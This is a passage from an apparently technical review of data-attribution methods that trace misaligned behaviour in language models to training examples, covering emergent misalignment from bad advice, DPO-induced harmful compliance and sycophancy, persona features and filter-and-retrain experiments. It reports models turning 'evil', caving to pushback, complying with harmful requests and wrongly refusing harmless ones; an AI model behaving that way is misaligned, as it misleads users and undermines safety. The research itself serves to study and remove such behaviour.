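The rate seems to behave more like an average than a sum. Suppose each example has its own misalignment rate and the model's rate is their average. Then the fifth with the highest scores must average 65%, since 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 40 = 45, and the fifth with the lowest scores must average 5%, since 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 55 = 45. Removing a random fifth would leave the rate unchanged, which matches the result. Training on a random 5% of the data also gave slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, which is hard to explain if the rate is a sum.

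Paulo and colleagues ran an experiment that provides a rough check of the averaging model. They sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal bins and trained a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the top bin raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the bottom bin lowered it by about 20. If a random tenth gives about 45%, the two bins gave about 65% and 25%. The top bin fits the averaging model well, but the bottom bin doesn't, because the averaging model predicts almost no misalignment there. So training on only the lowest-ranked examples still produces misalignment, and these examples seem to lower the rate mainly by diluting worse ones.

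The ten bins also test the middle of the ranking. The misalignment rate rose with the score across the whole range, though not at every step. Removing only the two ends could not show this, because the results would be the same if the data contained a few very bad examples, a few that counteract them and a large uniform middle.

Very small subsets of the data can be enough to produce the behaviour. One 5% subset produced it at a rate of up to 60%, and another at only 20%. When Paulo and colleagues repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the top 1%, or 59 examples, recovered most of the misalignment, while the bottom 1% produced almost none.

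These experiments don't test whether the scores predict the size of an effect. A cosine similarity has no units, so it can't be read as the number of points a removal will take off the misalignment rate. Adding up scores would also miss the averaging pattern. A developer can use the scores to choose which examples to remove first, but would have to retrain to find out how much removing them lowers the rate.

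### What the highest-scored examples have in common

The bad advice near the top of the ranking tends to be absurd. For example, a paralegal who wants to learn programming asks about courses in the language Go, and the answer recommends COBOL or a certificate in typewriting. Near the bottom, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course in agile methods, and the answer recommends a free beginners' course, which is poor advice but hardly dangerous.

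Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with the influence scores, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. An example's training loss and length predicted little or nothing. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of which property makes an example matter.

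Part of the explanation may be that some examples are better at teaching the model to give bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, versus about 95% for models trained on all of it. So a low score partly reflects that an example teaches the model less overall, and the ranking doesn't isolate what makes bad career advice spread to other topics.

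WildGuard was a strong baseline in an easier setting, where half the examples were good advice. It had a 0.9998 chance of rating a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. All of the examples in WildGuard's worst-ranked fifth were bad advice, as were 96% of those in EK-FAC's. Yet removing EK-FAC's choices and retraining gave a slightly lower misalignment rate than removing WildGuard's. A classifier's accuracy at separating good data from bad is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds the data that does the most damage.

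The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. For all ten, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left a less misaligned model than removing the least influential fifth. But for a set of bad advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two copies of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the difference between models.

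Retraining on data filtered by Qwen or Llama models' scores usually moved OLMo's misalignment rate in the right direction, but by less than filtering by OLMo's own scores did. Scores did not consistently transfer better between models of the same family. A developer could save compute by scoring the data on a smaller model, but would lose an unpredictable part of the effect. The disagreement between models also counts against any explanation based only on the text, since an example that mattered just because it was obviously wrong should matter for every model.

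### Influence on a direction in the model

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues use a direction v in the activations as the query. If a(x) stands for the activations at one layer for a test input x, the measured output is v · a(x). Its gradient with respect to the weights is Jₓᵀv, where Jₓ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. For weights up to that layer, the gradient of the loss on a training example z also passes through the activations. It equals J_zᵀg(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Apart from a constant factor, the influence function becomes

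score(z) = −vᵀ Jₓ H⁻¹ J_zᵀ g(z)

This takes as much compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions by leaving parts out. Replacing the curvature H with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does, leaves the product JₓJ_zᵀ in the middle. Replacing that with the identity too gives

score(z) ≈ −v · g(z)

Training moves the activations against the gradient of the loss. So −g(z) points roughly from the activations on the model's own answer towards those on the training answer. Substituting the difference between them gives the projection difference, which researchers had already proposed in earlier work on persona vectors:

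score(z) ≈ v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

The vector filter leaves out the model's own answer and scores each example by v · a(training answer). It needs no generated text, but it ignores what the model already does. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 3 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 2.9. A second training answer has a projection of 2, and the model's own answer has 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, though that example would teach the model almost nothing new. The projection difference method ranks the second higher, because the differences are 0.1 and 2.

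Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples. The times for the two gradient methods don't include estimating the curvature.

| Method | What it computes for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | a gradient with respect to the weights | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | a gradient with respect to the weights | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | activations, and an answer generated by the model | 142 seconds |
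| Vector filter | activations | 57 seconds |

They then filtered four data sets and retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the filtered data. The sets covered extreme political opinions, code with security holes, dangerous medical advice, and school maths problems with wrong solutions. Half the examples in each set were bad and the rest were benign. A judge rated the retrained models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy.

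For Qwen and the "evil" trait, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The faster methods were competitive on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembles the test questions. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Gradients seem to help most when the bad data looks nothing like the behaviour it causes. For sycophancy, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic (about 5%) before fine-tuning, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods for both traits.

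Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples often produced a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. With the insecure code, the score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full data set and about ten times higher after training on the selected subset.

These tests are easier than the one on bad career advice, because half the data is benign and a method can do well just by separating the halves. The scores from ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four data sets, yet removing either method's top-ranked examples reduced the trait. Many different groups of examples can therefore pass a filter-and-retrain test.

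Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a real data set of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people, of which 2 to 3% is toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The improvement in safety is small on a scale of 100, but it took very little compute.

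### Preference data

Developers usually train chatbots further on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a side effect of this training in OLMo 2 7B. According to Goodfire's summary of the same title, the model learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused.

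Their method needs no named trait. The models from before and after DPO both answer a set of test prompts, and the average difference between their activations is the behaviour vector. For each training pair, the method subtracts the earlier model's activations on the rejected answer from its activations on the preferred one. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour vector. This score is much like the projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own.

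In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed the 30,000 pairs with the highest scores and retrained, which eliminated 63% of the behaviour. Their method beat both gradient-based attribution and a language model judge. This result matters more than most in this area because the behaviour came from a real training pipeline, not from data that researchers had made bad on purpose.

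Blank and colleagues then tried the same method on sycophancy. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then pushed back with a line such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, chosen by score, did not reduce the 32% rate.

The preference data still caused the sycophancy. About half of it consists of pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. When Blank and colleagues trained on only these pairs, the sycophancy rate was 35%. When they trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, it was 0.6%.

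Reading the pairs would not have revealed this. Only 11 pairs in the data set involve a user correcting a fact, and in none of them does the model give in to a wrong user. A judge found that about 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers endorsed the user's stance. But the preferred and rejected answers came from different models. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and training on thousands of the larger model's answers to unrelated questions seems to have moved OLMo towards that model's other habits as well. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates.

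If every pair contributes a little to sycophancy, removing a small group will barely reduce it. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced as much sycophancy as the full data set, so a developer could delete 70% of the data at random without reducing sycophancy. Removing 60,000 pairs would help only if the ranking had found pairs that contributed far more than the rest.

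The ranking method could have been bad at finding such pairs. To test this, Blank and colleagues used another method that scores each pair by how much a system prompt describing the trait raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With one set of training settings, training on the top 25,000 pairs made the model less than 3 points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs did, and with another set there was no difference. On a different preference data set, the same method did find pairs that made the model more sycophantic. A diffuse signal is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for models of 7 to 8 billion weights and this one kind of sycophancy.

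*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), by contrast, measures sycophancy at several stages of training in open models and finds that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning establish most of it, while preference training often adds little or nothing. The two results can be reconciled because the effect of the preference stage depends on which models wrote the answers. Blank and colleagues found that Tülu 3 8B, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO stage, but its sycophancy more than doubled when they replaced the answers with pairs from the large and small Qwen models. Filtering the preference pairs can't remove sycophancy that comes from earlier stages.

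Filtering has had poor results on ordinary chatbot habits too. Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried language model judges, probes, methods based on activations and gradient methods such as EK-FAC. On most behaviours, none beat removing random documents. For example, removing 10% of the documents, chosen by attribution, did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings are valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contain "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern". They also found that training on a narrow subset of the data reproduced most of the general habits of an assistant. Any one part of the data may be enough to bring out a habit the pretrained model already has, in which case removing one part would not remove the habit.

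The methods did work on a mixture of benign data and data that causes emergent misalignment. A language model judge did best there, and a probe came second. This fits the results with WildGuard, since a judge can do well when the main task is to tell bad data from good.

### Documents behind a persona

One leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that pretraining gives a model an internal representation of villainous characters, which fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the pretraining documents responsible.

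Researchers fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice and on harmless advice from the same fields, then compared the models' activations using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, some with a recognisable meaning. From the features that harmful advice had strengthened, they selected about 30 per model and added each one's direction to the activations of a well-behaved model. Adding one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on harmful advice. Across the models, the features that fine-tuning had strengthened most were not the ones with the strongest effects when added.

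Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that could produce misalignment. The top documents included stories about dark villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. But a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it. The developers of these models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used an open collection as a substitute. They could not afford to pretrain a model without the top documents, so they did not run a filter-and-retrain test.

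They instead tested whether fine-tuning on the documents produces misalignment. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because a text that can produce a behaviour may not be what produced it. The result also depended on the form of the text.

| Fine-tuning data, Gemma 3 27B | Highest misalignment rate | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up and paired with a prompt | 4.58% | 32.08% |
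| Questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Questions and answers that a language model wrote from random documents | 3.96% | not reported alongside |

The human-written text mostly made the models incoherent. The model-written question-and-answer pairs worked better. Across models and settings, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs based on the chosen documents as with pairs based on random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). That supports a link between the subject matter and the disposition. The evidence for individual rates is thin because Vetter and colleagues used one seed and rated 240 answers per model, and the highest rate was 25 of 240. Their results also can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of text written by a language model.

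### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether filtering gives weak results because the scores pick the wrong examples or because removing those examples is the wrong way to use them. They studied abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They measured the average log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 such questions and scored the fine-tuning data with EK-FAC.

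They took the 2.5% of examples with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. For each group, they retrained after deleting the examples, after doubling their weight in the loss, and after rewriting their answers but not their questions. Some of the new answers were abstentions, and others gave an answer where the model should abstain. They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and kept the training order the same in every run. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

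Deleting or doubling the chosen examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted, and other changes in weight didn't help. Rewriting the chosen examples changed abstention in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did.

Deleting an example removes only the effect of its old answer, which may be very small. One high-scoring question asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the training answer declined to give one. If the model would have declined anyway, the example's gradient is small and deleting it changes almost nothing, whereas replacing the refusal with an invented number would push the model strongly the other way. Rewriting is therefore a stronger intervention than deletion for almost any example, so the most important comparison is with rewriting random examples. That comparison shows that the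 scores find examples where a new answer has an unusually large effect, but not that the original answers caused the behaviour. Testing that would require retraining without them.

The advantage over random examples was less consistent when Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo 2 7B. In this table, higher scores on the two tests mean safer behaviour.

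| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | highest scores | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Deleted | random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | highest scores | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewritten to refuse | random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | highest scores | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewritten to comply | random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

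Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered the scores slightly less than deleting random ones. Rewriting the top-ranked examples so that they complied lowered the scores far more than rewriting random ones on HarmBench, but by almost exactly the same amount on WildJailbreak.

The failure of deletion here doesn't contradict the results on bad career advice, where Paulo and colleagues removed the top fifth of the data rather than 2.5%. Removing that fifth lowered the misalignment rate by 5 points. If the effect shrank in proportion, removing 2.5% would lower the rate by only about 0.6 points, which would be hard to detect even with 12 runs. The data set Paulo and colleagues used also taught a single lesson, while Luo and colleagues used general fine-tuning data, in which many other examples could teach a model when to refuse.

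Rewriting also made the model refuse more harmless requests, a side effect that deletion largely avoided. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the top-ranked examples to refuse, the score on XSTest, where a lower score means more wrongful refusals, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. When they rewrote random examples instead, it was 0.504. The top-ranked examples affected refusal in general, including refusals that the developer wouldn't want.

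## When an attribution can stand in for a matched run

Removing the highest-scored fifth of the bad career advice lowered OLMo's misalignment rate, but removing 60,000 high-scoring preference pairs did not change its sycophancy. A developer who relied on the scores instead of retraining would have predicted the first result correctly but not the second. Researchers disagree about when it is safe to skip retraining, partly because they disagree about what an attribution should match.

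### What researchers want from the scores

Some researchers think that attribution scores can replace many training runs. Park and colleagues claimed that their method, TRAK, could use a handful of trained models to match methods that need thousands. Ilyas and Engstrom make a stronger case for MAGIC. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instruction data, each time leaving out a random 1%. MAGIC's predictions of the test loss had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the real results, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the other methods. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those of the other methods were wrong by orders of magnitude. If a calculation that takes as much compute as three to five training runs can predict the result of any small removal, researchers have little reason to train hundreds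 of models.

Paulo and colleagues are more cautious. They use scores to find candidate examples and retraining to check them, and they warn that correlations between sets of scores may mislead because nobody knows the true influence of any one example. Checking by retraining also makes practical sense. If the scores pick the wrong group, a developer who retrains loses some compute, but one who doesn't may delete harmless data and release a model that still has the disposition.

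A third position is that retraining averaged over seeds is the wrong standard for explaining one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction, taken over seeds, into two parts:

average error = (prediction − F(S))² + variance due to the seed

No attribution method can reduce the last term, because the data didn't cause it. Given the seed noise that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, even a perfect prediction of F(S) would leave unexplained 77% of the variance between single runs trained on random halves of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the seed and predict how that one run would have changed with different training data.

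In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about Data Shapley, a method that scores an example by its average effect when added to smaller training sets. The usual version relies on retraining, so it gives an example the same score for every model the training procedure could produce. Their version computes scores during a single run, with negligible extra time in its fastest form, and they apply it to pretraining. Its speed isn't evidence that the scores predict what would happen without the data.

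In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call seed-averaged retraining an important target but "not the only ground truth" for explaining a particular model. Their models build each prediction from a few prototypes, which are vectors that training keeps close to groups of similar passages. Researchers can run a test without retraining by switching prototypes off. When the team suppressed 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, all linked to sexual content by keyword, the average rating for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, and text quality hardly changed.

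That experiment shows that the prototypes affect the output, but not that the nearby training passages caused the behaviour. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that retraining could also change the layers that decide which prototypes become active, and call for retraining studies. Bae and colleagues also proposed a standard that doesn't require retraining from scratch, a small adjustment to a finished network that they call the proximal Bregman response function.

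A made-up case shows why the dispute over seeds matters. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with seed 1 and releases it. Its misalignment rate is 45%, and the same run without a group of examples G gives 30%. With seed 2, the rate is 45% with G and 60% without it. G therefore adds 15 points to the released chatbot's rate but has no effect when averaged over the two seeds. Both results are correct. The 15 points help explain the released chatbot, while the average helps the developer plan the next one, since deleting G before training with a new seed would not lower the rate on average.

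Ilyas and Engstrom test MAGIC against matched runs, so the objection to averaging is not a reason to trust scores over matched runs. They also point out that a perfect method for single models would give the average too, but the reverse does not hold.

With a fixed seed, the effect measured by a single rerun without an example also includes the drift that Speck and Shepard saw after replacing a row with any text at all. The measurement is accurate for that run, but it is weak evidence of whether the example's content mattered.

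### From random subsets to a chosen group

MAGIC's correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 come from deleting random examples, but a developer would delete the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the scores of the 5,900 pieces of bad advice follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The summed scores of 59 random examples have a standard deviation of about 7.6. The top 59 examples average about 2.7 each, so their sum is about 157, or 20 standard deviations above the average for a random subset. A method can therefore predict the effects of deleting random subsets almost perfectly and still be untested on deletions like this one.

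The evidence on chosen groups mostly supports the scores' ranking. Removing training images that SOURCE identified changed a classifier's answers, and Paulo and colleagues changed the misalignment rate in the predicted direction by filtering either end of their ranking. The evidence on the size of the effect is weaker. MAGIC is the best candidate for predicting it, but its correlations fell as Ilyas and Engstrom increased the share of examples removed at random from 1% to 20%. Its predictions could fail at a much smaller share if the removed examples all affect the result in the same direction.

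### From loss on a query to a judged disposition

Most of the high correlations are for loss, which changes smoothly as the weights change. A misalignment rate depends on generated text, a judge and a cut-off. Paulo and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 3 out of 9, but their gradient was based on the average score. If a group of examples lowers many answers from 9 to 6, removing it raises the average without changing the rate.

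In their experiment, the results looked much the same with a slightly higher or lower cut-off, or with the average score. The scores from their judge, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of about 0.9 with GPT-4.1-mini's on the same task, so roughly a fifth of the variance in one judge's scores was not shared with the other. This noise matters less when comparing two groups of models than when ranking individual answers.

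The evidence for this step is therefore encouraging for emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models but discouraging for the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied, though redundancy may have contributed more to that failure than the judge did.

### From single scores to a joint effect

Attribution methods usually assume that a small share of the training data is responsible for a behaviour. *LMD3* (2024) calls this the data attribution hypothesis, but drops the requirement that the share be small and measures how densely the whole training set covers text like the query.

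When the assumption is false, single scores can be correct and still mislead. Suppose the misalignment rate after training on m pieces of interchangeable bad advice is

45% × (1 − exp(−m/100))

The rate is 20% with 59 examples, 43% with 295, and 45% with all 5,900. The curve is flat at 5,900 examples, so removing a random half would change almost nothing, and the exact derivative for each example is practically zero. The scores also add up to practically zero, although removing all the examples would lower the rate by 45 points.

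The bad career advice behaves somewhat like this, since a random 5% of it was enough to produce the full misalignment rate. Paulo and colleagues found that 1% was not enough unless they repeated the examples, but that 1% was only 59 examples, which make four training steps in batches of 16, and the learning rate was still rising over the first ten steps.

Paulo and colleagues say that their scores can't reveal interactions between types of examples. Datamodels with interaction terms can represent them, but fitting one takes hundreds of runs. The evidence against using scores in place of a matched run is clearest for these interactions. A developer who suspects that some data is redundant has to remove all of it together, and can't rely on the size of each example's score to find it.

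### From small models to large ones

Developers would like to compute scores on a small model and use them for a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changing the data affects both in the same way. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million weights on each of ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by automatic selection methods. They increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the size. The largest models had 19 times as many weights as the smallest and took about 370 times as much compute.

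They then compared the models' losses on six test sets. Across the ten training sets, the losses of models with 57 million weights generally correlated highly with those of the largest models. At 40 million weights, the correlations remained high on four test sets but were poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. On some other tests, the small models' losses correlated closely with the large models' even though the small models answered no better than chance. This is possible because the loss can change when the model's probabilities shift too little to change its answer.

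With only ten training sets, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.98 if the correlation across them were 0.9. The training sets also differed from one another much more than a data set differs from a copy with a few hundred examples removed, so this is a fairly easy test.

Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK attribution scores on image classifiers of different widths and measured how well the scores predicted the behavior of retrained copies of the largest. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the smaller networks used as proxies were 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the proxies were more than 1,000 times smaller. But a score of 0.21 explains only about 4% of the rank variance, so a small proxy had little accuracy to lose. They also warn that better estimators might depend more on model size.

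In a more demanding experiment on language models, they used scores from proxies with 125 million to 760 million weights to choose pretraining data for a model with 760 million. Every proxy did much better than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy was about half the large model's size and took a quarter of its compute. Losses on whole data sets had stayed closely related across much larger gaps in size. The proxy seems to need to be closer in size to the large model for picking out the best data than for predicting which of two very different data sets is better.

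The proxy's architecture also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy from the same architecture family approximated the target model's scores well, even when its capacity differed. Proxies with a different architecture failed, even when the researchers trained them to imitate the target's outputs. Scores from untrained networks were still somewhat informative, which suggests that part of what these scores measure doesn't depend on what the model learned.

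Attribution scores for dispositions transfer only partly between models. Paulo and colleagues computed scores on Qwen 2.5 models with about 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, then used each model's scores to filter data for the others. Scores tended to transfer best between models of neighbouring size. Even so, when the 14B model's scores were used to filter data for the 7B model, they produced only about half the gap in misalignment that the 7B model's own scores did. The evidence supports using a smaller model of the same architecture to choose candidates, but not to predict how much the large model will change.

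### From supervised fine-tuning to pretraining or reinforcement learning

Most of the favourable results come from short fine-tuning runs on fixed data. The evidence from pretraining is much weaker. The best method that Dagli and colleagues tested on small pretrained models explained about 3% of the rank variance. Speck and Shepard inserted an invented passage early in pretraining, and its effect had faded by the end. Like TracIn, the scores that Wang and colleagues propose computing during training could overcount early learning that later fades.

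In reinforcement learning, removing some early answers changes what the model writes later, and a score based on the saved answers can't reflect that change. Nautiyal's BehaviorTrace experiments, on one small model, also give little reason to rely on such scores in reinforcement learning.

### What a matched pretraining run delivers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications. They chose which documents to remove by topic, not by attribution score. Their strongest filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training.

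All the models had the same architecture and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on a little of their remaining data twice. This repetition is a second difference between the runs, but it probably matters less than a difference in total tokens would have.

The target was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Attribution would also have needed a corrected test, since scores computed from the original could have been high for text that teaches test-taking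 tricks.

The models also answered questions that a list of scores could not:

- On tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.
- The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.
- When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it, so deleting the text did not remove the ability to work with such information.

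An attribution score predicts one measured output, which the researcher has to choose in advance, whereas researchers can run new tests on a trained model later. In principle, MAGIC could differentiate through both the pretraining and the later fine-tuning, but it would extrapolate from the slope at full data, so its prediction might be badly wrong for a model trained without any data on the topic.

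O'Brien and colleagues repeated their prompt and activation attacks three times and their fine-tuning attacks four times. Their error bars reflect these repeats, but not how much the results would change with a different pretraining seed. That variation may not matter much for knowledge that falls to chance level, but it would matter for a five-point change in a disposition.

Filtering may also work less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that filtered out toxic or harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. They speculate that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas tendencies such as toxicity need no precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents. If so, removing the obvious documents could leave a disposition unchanged, and only a matched run would reveal this.

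### Screening by score and confirming with runs

A developer can use attribution scores to choose a group of training examples, then test that group with matched runs. Suppose the 5,900 pieces of bad advice give a misalignment rate of 45%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs with different seeds. The 6 points is an assumption, and the number of runs needed depends heavily on it.

1. Train on the full data with three seeds, and average the attribution scores from the three models.
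2. Choose the highest-scored fifth, or 1,180 examples, as the candidate group.
3. Retrain without that group using new seeds. In a control arm, remove a random fifth instead, drawn afresh for every run.
4. Measure misalignment with questions that played no part in computing the scores.

The number of runs needed in each arm is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (change to detect)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size.

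| Change in the misalignment rate | Runs per arm | Runs in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 63 | 126 |
| 5 points | 23 | 46 |
| 7 points | 12 | 24 |
| 10 points | 6 | 12 |

A t-test needs about one more run per arm because it has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. With 12 runs per arm, as Paulo and colleagues used, a real change of 5 points would reach significance only about half the time if the standard deviation were 6.

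If sampling 440 answers per model contributes 2.4 points of the 6, asking for ten times as many answers cuts the 23 runs to 20. Giving each filtered run the same seed as a control run could save more runs. If the paired rates had a correlation of 0.5, about 12 pairs would be enough, but the developer can't know the correlation before running some pairs.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many runs are needed. If six runs in each arm have an observed standard deviation of 6 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 10.5, so detecting a 5-point change could take anywhere from about 11 to about 70 runs per arm.

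The scores save runs by reducing the number of groups to test. Without them, the developer might sort the data by topic into five equal groups and test each one against the same control arm. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each test would need a 1% threshold, which takes 34 runs per arm and 204 in all. Using the scores to pick one group reduces the total to 49, including the three models used for scoring. But if the scores pick the right group only 60% of the time, the chance of detecting it falls from 80% to 48%.

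A null result doesn't rule out the data as the cause, because the scores may have missed the responsible group or the remaining data may produce the same behavior. It also helps to train on the candidate group alone and compare the result with training on a random group of the same size. Paulo and colleagues found that the highest-scored tenth gave about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, a difference that three or four runs per arm should detect. Such a result would show that the examples can produce the disposition, but not that the full model got it from them.

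The same design would require far too much compute for most pretraining. At the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, 46 runs would use about 25 trillion tokens. With one run per arm and a known standard deviation of 6 points, the developer could reliably detect only changes of about 24 points or more.

Explaining an existing chatbot takes fewer runs if the developer kept the seed and can reproduce the training exactly. Rerunning the training without the candidate group then measures that group's effect on the chatbot, with noise only from sampling the answers. With 4,400 answers from each model, the difference in misalignment rates would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The developer should also rerun the same seed a few times with random groups removed. If the rate changes just as much in those reruns, the chatbot was sensitive to almost any change in its data, and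 the effect isn't specific to the candidate group.
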